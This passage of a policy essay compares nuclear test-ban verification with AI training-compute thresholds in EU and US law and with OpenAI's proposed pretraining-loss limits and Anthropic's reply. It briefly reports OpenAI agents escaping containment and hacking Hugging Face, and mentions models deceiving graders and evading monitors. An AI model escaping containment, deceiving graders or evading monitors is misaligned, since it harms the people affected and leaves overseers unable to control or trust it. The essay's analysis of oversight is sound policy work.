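This makes *Y* about 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons, for a bomb packed against the rock. If a hard-rock cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield was 400 to 800 tons. The magnitude therefore fits the American account, but it fits a 20-ton charge of ordinary explosive equally well, and it also fits a small earthquake.

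On 6 February Floyd announced that the treaty organisation's network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February Floyd disclosed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at the time of the alleged test. They were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so their cause could not be assessed with confidence from those data alone. The two statements are narrowly compatible, but the first seemed to clear China. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by CSIS, cited the first statement after a search of geological databases had found no seismic event at the site. The second statement is the better guide. It is also hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion,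 since the network's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart.

Outside experts could not settle whether China tested a nuclear weapon on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal with strong compressional waves relative to its shear waves, as an explosion would produce. NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method and found 30 candidate events in the wider region, 12 of them on June 22. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. A more sensitive search therefore also produces more non-nuclear events to rule out.

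The public evidence does not prove the charge. Washington may well have more evidence, because DiNanno also described planned yields and the Chinese army's motive for concealment, which a seismogram cannot show. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) reports that American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve their ability to detect muffled tests.

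### What the ban did constrain

Even if the accusation is true, what China could have learned depends on the yield of the tests. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's findings, tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton can help to improve implosion designs and to prove compact ones. That is useful to a weapons programme, but developing an advanced thermonuclear weapon requires much more.

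A thermonuclear weapon has two stages. A fission bomb, usually boosted by a little fusion fuel at its core, explodes first, and its radiation compresses a second stage that releases most of the energy. Designers have to know that the boosting works and that the first stage delivers enough energy to drive the second, and it is very hard to be sure of either without a test explosion of several kilotons or more. All five recognised nuclear powers tested thermonuclear devices before relying on them. The council reports that American designers had explored more advanced concepts but would have needed several multi-kiloton tests to turn them into weapons. The monitoring network would probably detect tests of that size.

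The experiments that a new thermonuclear design needs are large enough to detect, so forbidding them restricts the design. This is a good argument for test bans, and it holds even if yield reveals nothing about a design. The council concluded that under a ban, states can deploy with confidence only weapons within the range of what they have already tested. An exception is a state that steals a tested design or receives one from an ally.

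The restriction is tightest for countries that have run few tests. The United States can draw on more than a thousand and China on 45. India said one of its explosions in May 1998 was a successful thermonuclear test. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior scientist in that test programme, said the device had fallen well short of its intended yield. The Indian government rejected this, but it has kept to its testing moratorium since 1998, so it has not run another test that could settle the dispute.

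## The training-compute thresholds in European and American law

Under European and American law, a developer that trains a model above a compute threshold takes on extra duties of testing and disclosure. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Developers may still train models of any size, whereas the 150-kiloton limit made larger nuclear tests illegal.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts). The total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents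 and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold because of its test results or its number of users.

The American figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California kept the number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review, the act defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Its developer must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the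 state within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act will apply nearly the same definitions from 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. New York also originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but legislators replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

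The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, but California's government needs a new law to change the state's. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, and asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead. The first are due by 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft further safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), but such an order doesn't change the definition in the statute.

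### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows a model's active parameters, *N*, and its training tokens, *D*, can apply the standard estimate of pretraining compute, 6*ND*.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published both numbers: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

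DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of parameters, so it uses just 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a third of the European threshold. An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

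DeepSeek's reported chip time offers a check on the total number of operations. Spread over about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, the total comes to roughly 340 trillion operations per second on each chip. The chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers is just under 1,000 trillion, and large training runs commonly reach about a third of the rated speed. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the same chip handles twice as fast. American law counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one each, so the number format a developer picks can affect how soon it reaches the threshold.

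The formula also leaves out post-training. This hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, where post-training took about 0.2% of the chip-hours, but it matters more now that reinforcement learning can take 17% of a pipeline, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports.

### Why legislators chose compute

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the factors California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the statute's definitions. They include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

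A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months. By contrast, it can't test a model until the model exists, or learn how many people use it until after release. A compute threshold also exempts developers who can't afford large runs. At DeepSeek's speed and the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, so no university department will cross that threshold by accident.

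Training compute also ranks models by capability fairly well when developers use the same methods. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, they scored as follows.

| Model | Training compute (6ND) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 87% |

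Developers copy one another's methods, so at any one date the most capable models tend to be among those that took the most compute.

Some advocates of AI verification go much further. They compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and plutonium, and argue that tracking this scarce resource covers nearly all the risk. On this view, building a dangerous AI system requires a great many advanced chips, just as building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, however good the designers are. Chips are also easy to trace to their source, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and only a handful of factories use those machines. In principle, governments could halt the development of more powerful AI by seizing the chips.

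The comparison with nuclear material holds for the supply chain but is weaker in other respects. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades used 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Physics limits how far a designer can reduce that amount, but there is no known minimum for the compute needed to produce a given AI capability. A bomb also uses up its material, whereas anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, then published the weights, which can run on 16 of the same chips. A government that tracked every large training run would therefore have a good idea of who could build the next frontier model, but would know much less about who could use the previous one.

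### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the two models tied on MMLU, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 59% to Llama's 51% on graduate-level science questions and 90% to 74% on mathematics problems. Part of its lead came from distillation, since DeepSeek used outputs of its own R1 reasoning models in post-training. Still, a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have ranked the weaker model higher.

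*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast such savings accumulate. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Each model gets a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and a model is expected to score 50% when the two are equal. GPT-4o is rated 1.77 and GPT-5 is rated 2.65.

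They then related capability to training compute:

$$A = k\ln C + b$$

Here *A* is capability, *C* is training compute, *k* is what extra compute is worth, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. To separate *k* from *b*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, in three generations of Llama. This gave an average *k* of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the strongest models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can take that gain as extra capability, or keep capability fixed and cut compute by a factor of

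$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

every year.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, mainly because *k* depends on twelve models from one company. Each Llama generation gives a different estimate, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold saving. The table shows what this means for a capability that first takes 10^26 operations.

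| Yearly saving | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (Llama 2 models only) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9× (models with the best methods) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 20× (Llama 3.1 models only) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

On the central estimate, a model that would have crossed the American threshold can be trained two years later without crossing the European one. At the slowest rate in the table, this takes only a few months longer.

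The true figures may be higher or lower. The calculation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many advances help little in small runs and more as runs grow. If so, the savings shrink as the required run shrinks, and 2.8 × 10^24 is too low for the second year. But Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which reach a given level with less compute of their own. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would have a strong reason to distil.

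### Frontier models below the American line

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said the totals include post-training.

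This is stronger evidence against the 10^26 threshold than any estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Under New York's law, as DWT describes it, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new *frontier model* and report incidents involving one. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the law would not require a transparency report or incident reports for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model was.

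McCandlish draws a similar conclusion. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. The change would also make the American threshold match the European one. But at a sixfold yearly saving in compute, a tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

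He also blamed the 10^26 threshold for a gap that became public in 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. A lower compute threshold might not have changed that. In New York's closely related law, a critical safety incident generally has to involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside such a definition even if the model had been trained with 10^27 operations.

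Anthropic's disclosure also bears on whether outsiders can verify compute, which California's statute addresses. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov recalled that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he reworked his estimate on the assumption that the true figure was about a quarter of that. Nesov follows this subject closely, and he had chip supplies, prices and profit margins to reason from. An inspector inside the data centre could make a far more accurate estimate, but neither American law provides for such an inspector, so a regulator who wants to know whether a model crossed the threshold depends largely on its developer.

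### Whether a crude filter is good enough

The main arguments over these thresholds date from 2024. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that they were shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from 2023. By the 6ND estimate, training the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. She also pointed to gains that training compute doesn't measure, such as those from giving a finished model tools or more time to compute an answer. No model then in use had reached 10^26 operations, so the American threshold did nothing about harms that existing models might already be causing.

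Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, gave the best defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argued that a developer's obligations should then depend mainly on that closer look, including tests of what the model can do. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing.

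Treating the thresholds as a filter answers much of Hooker's critique, because a filter needs only a rough correlation between compute and danger. Neither Falcon 180B nor Llama 3 8B undermines this defence. Regulators would have examined Falcon 180B, found it mediocre and moved on. Nobody needed to examine Llama 3 8B first, because far stronger models existed in 2024. The defence fails only if a model that deserves a closer look falls below the threshold.

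In 2024 that was unlikely. Outside estimates put GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. The American threshold of 10^26 was about five times that estimate, and legislators could reasonably expect the next generation of leading models to cross it. Two years later, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released did not cross it. Hooker was right that the relation between compute and capability would change too fast for a fixed threshold, and the American one now misses models it was meant to catch.

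The European version has held up better. Its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes by designating individual models that fall below it. California's law gives regulators no equivalent power. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. Missing a capable model defeats that purpose too, because the state then learns nothing about the model from the company's required disclosures.

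Hooker proposed letting the threshold move, for example by covering a fixed share of the largest runs each year, and combining compute with other measures of risk. A threshold tied to the largest runs would rise as developers bought more chips. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would make the threshold less likely to catch a model that is dangerous because its developer needed less compute. Combining compute with other measures is the better of her two proposals. Biden's order had already gone a little way towards this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a much smaller model might be a concern.

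### What a low total rules out

Falcon 180B shows that a high compute total does not prove that a model is capable, because a developer can use a great deal of compute badly. A low total is more informative because the methods available at a given time limit what anyone can get from 10^25 operations. A verifier who confirms that a run stayed below that number can therefore rule out capabilities beyond the limit. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, the verifier knows *C* and needs the highest value of *b* that any developer has reached. Measuring compute more precisely doesn't help find that value, and developers guard their methods closely.

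In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, more clusters are big enough to exploit those advances. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He guessed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then would bring this down to about 10^26.

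His guess gives a rough estimate of how long a limit would keep such a model out of reach. To match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations, a developer would need methods three times as efficient as Anthropic's were. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that would take about seven months. With 10^25 operations, the methods would need to be thirty times as efficient, which would take about 23 months. A developer who could distil from Fable 5.0 might need less time, because the compute used to train Fable 5.0 doesn't appear in the new model's total.

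To keep ruling out the same capability, a limit would therefore have to fall by a factor of about six every year. That rate is based on data from before AI systems did much of the research into new methods. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of this research, in which case a sixfold yearly cut would be too small.

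## OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss and Anthropic's reply

A limit on training compute goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. A limit on pretraining loss would not have this problem, because a model's loss, its average error in predicting unseen text, falls whether the developer uses more chips, a better algorithm or better training data. If two laboratories reached the same loss, one with 10^26 operations and the other with 10^25, a compute limit set between those totals would stop only the first, while a loss limit would treat them alike.

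Among pretrained models, perplexity (the exponential of loss) also predicts performance on many tasks better than size or training compute does. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has stayed useful while newer models made many benchmarks obsolete.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures, along with a proposal by its chief scientist to base shared limits on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes a language model as a compressor. Storing a token takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a model that predicts text well can store it in little space. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large body of text, and that later techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

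### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. A model can score well by memorising if the test text resembles its training data, which may include almost anything public. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes them calling the internal codebase their best test text because they know it has not leaked. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and used this code for every model from GPT-3.5 on.

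GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Its perplexity was therefore

$$e^{0.99} \approx 2.69$$

Code is repetitive, so these values are lower than they would be for ordinary prose. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each value. The table adds the perplexity and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

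| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
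| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot and a model that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for years. Nobody could have predicted the last column from the second. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

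Seismologists could estimate the yield of a new explosion using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield, whereas Pachocki has a record of which abilities appeared at past loss values in one company's models. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

### The limits Pachocki proposed

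He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. Further limits would follow the first, each with its own milestone.

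Loss is convenient to limit because a developer can measure it during pretraining and stop the run before it reaches the limit. Most capability tests are informative only after post-training, when the model is already usable.

Pachocki set no number for the first limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that several OpenAI staff quickly told critics that the company was not making a specific proposal. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, disclosed that they had paused training and evaluation of their top models in September, which put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief notes that neither essay provides for outside checks.

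*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Loss values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Loss is not tied to the kind of test that safety teams use to decide what to do. It does not reflect progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

That last weakness makes it hard to judge the size of a step. Even an ideal predictor would fail to guess some tokens, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so loss has a floor above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, it removes about an eighth. Near the floor, a tiny fall in loss might bring a very large gain in ability, and limits evenly spaced in loss could differ greatly in the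 danger they allow.

### The faster fall since early 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

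The earlier rate is an average over periods of fast and slow decline. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz observes that it then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, was an exception. The steep fall that followed this long plateau covers less than a year of releases, so it would be rash to project it far ahead.

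The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. The test consists of code, and recent models train on more code than earlier ones, so they could improve faster on this test than they do in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, and some evidence supports him. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, measured open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the three results correlated strongly. He could not run that comparison on OpenAI's models.

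The curve also does not show why loss fell. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same values plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs. This distinction matters for an agreement because a compute limit can restrict only the bigger runs.

The plateau is a bigger problem for the proposal than the fall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat over most of that period, so a verifier who tracked only loss would have reported almost no progress.

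### A common unit and a common text

Two developers can report different losses for models that predict equally well. Loss is an average per token, and each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, but each one is easier on average, because a model that has seen the first half of a long word can usually guess the rest.

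The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text. If a model splits a text of *B* bytes into *n* tokens and has a loss of *L* per token, then

$$L_{\text{byte}} = \frac{nL}{B}$$

In a hypothetical example, two laboratories, A and B, must both observe a loss limit of 0.70 per token. A's tokenizer splits a 12,000-byte file into 3,000 tokens, and B's splits the same file into 4,000.

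| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Total loss | 2,400 | 2,640 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.220 |

A's model predicts the file better than B's, even though B appears to be well past the limit and A well short of it. With A's token count, B's loss would be 2,640 / 3,000 = 0.88. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* uses the same total to compare models with different tokenizers.

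Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment is easy, and they are right, since it takes one division if both laboratories use the same text.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan cautions that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A common text would have to be new to every model, and no company will give its private code to a rival. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it from time to time.

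A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built a benchmark that measures perplexity separately in 546 kinds of English and code, because a model that predicts one kind well may not predict another as well. Parties to an agreement who were worried about biological weapons would learn little from a model's loss on Python programs.

Even on the same text, the model with the lower loss isn't always the one that is right more often. Suppose one model's top guess is correct 80% of the time, and it gives the true token a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. Its loss is about 1.01. A second model is correct 70% of the time and gives the true token 0.6 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, so its loss is 0.84. Loss rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*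 (2026) proves more generally that choosing by perplexity will not always pick the more accurate model. This is probably a minor problem for large pretrained models, because the probabilities they assign tend to be fairly accurate.

A bigger obstacle is getting access to the model. Outsiders can roughly estimate compute from a data center's power use and heat, but they can't measure loss from outside. Someone has to run the test text through the pretrained model and know that it is the best one the developer has.

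### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and that the system with the lowest loss is one Anthropic uses but has not released.

Kaplan's main argument against a limit based on loss alone rests largely on OpenAI's figures. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, and Kaplan compared scores on it with the losses OpenAI had published. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal give these values:

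| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Faisal observes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

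Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's chart that two more recent models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, also came from a single pretraining run. If so, a verifier who had checked that run would have had nothing new to measure when the second model appeared.

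Loss still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so better pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly strong, but one with a higher loss may also be strong if its developer has put enough work into it after pretraining.

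This is a serious problem for a loss limit, which needs to put an upper bound on what models can do. Kaplan's comparison shows that a verifier who confirms that a developer has stayed above a loss of 0.76 can't conclude from this that the developer's models are unable to do certain things.

Pachocki's partial answer is that GPT-4's pretraining made step-by-step reasoning possible. OpenAI then built its reasoning models on that ability. On this view, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that the model gained in pretraining, so its gains should eventually run out if the pretraining loss is fixed. That may be true, and it fits every figure in the table. But nobody knows how much more reinforcement learning could draw out of a model with a loss of 0.76, and such models already solve open problems in mathematics.

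### What Kaplan wants to measure instead

Kaplan gives two drawbacks besides the fact that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, he warns that developers could shift the reported loss through choices about how they train and how they format the test. He also expects that if a limit keeps developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes him as calling possibly "a more dangerous path".

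The concern is reasonable, because during reinforcement learning a model may find ways to score well that its developer never intended, such as deceiving its grader. Faisal says a limit would probably lead developers to pretrain smaller models and then train them much harder with reinforcement learning. Of two equally capable models, the one that met the limit might then be less trustworthy.

Kaplan doesn't reject limits altogether. He proposes tracking three things together: how capable finished models are, on a scale like the Epoch index; whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

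These are closer than loss to what governments fear, but they are harder to measure, and the auditors are essential. Lifland noted that one internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Testing only public models would have underestimated Anthropic's ability by about 7 points. An index score can also understate what a model can do if its developer hasn't tried hard to get its best performance. According to oaoage, Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

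### How much progress a limit would leave

Kaplan's figures show that models can improve at a fixed loss but give little indication of how fast they generally do so. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the speed from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters.

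For each model he measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model, corrected for its tokenizer, on text written after every model's training data ended. He then fitted the equation

$$S = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma t$$

where *S* is the finished model's score on the Epoch index, *L* the loss of its pretrained base and *t* its release date. The coefficient γ is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. Ivanov put it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models, with no restriction on loss, improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is

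$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 52\%$$

with an interval of 35% to 75%. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores, so the straight-line fit is good for such a simple model.

If these rates held under a limit, developers would take almost three years to make the progress they would otherwise make in eighteen months. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but adds that this might still be worthwhile.

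Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer to closed models, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. The developers of all 19 models were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, a company such as OpenAI would move people and chips from pretraining to post-training, and its gains at a fixed loss would probably speed up. In the 11 months between releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI gained 22 points at nearly the same loss, more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. But that gain included the one-time move to reasoning models, which Ivanov's sample leaves out because every model in it already reasons.

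The error could also go the other way. Distillation from a larger model raises a small model's score with little or no change in its own pretraining loss. Some of the 6.9 points may come from distilling larger models with better pretraining, including closed ones. A limit that covered every developer would eventually stop better teacher models from being developed, and progress at a fixed loss might then slow to less than half the normal rate. Ivanov's "at most" is too strong because his regression describes progress without a limit, and a limit would change the behaviour it describes.

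### Gaming and unused methods

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, analysed a simple version of the proposal in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would help, but less than some other ways of slowing down.

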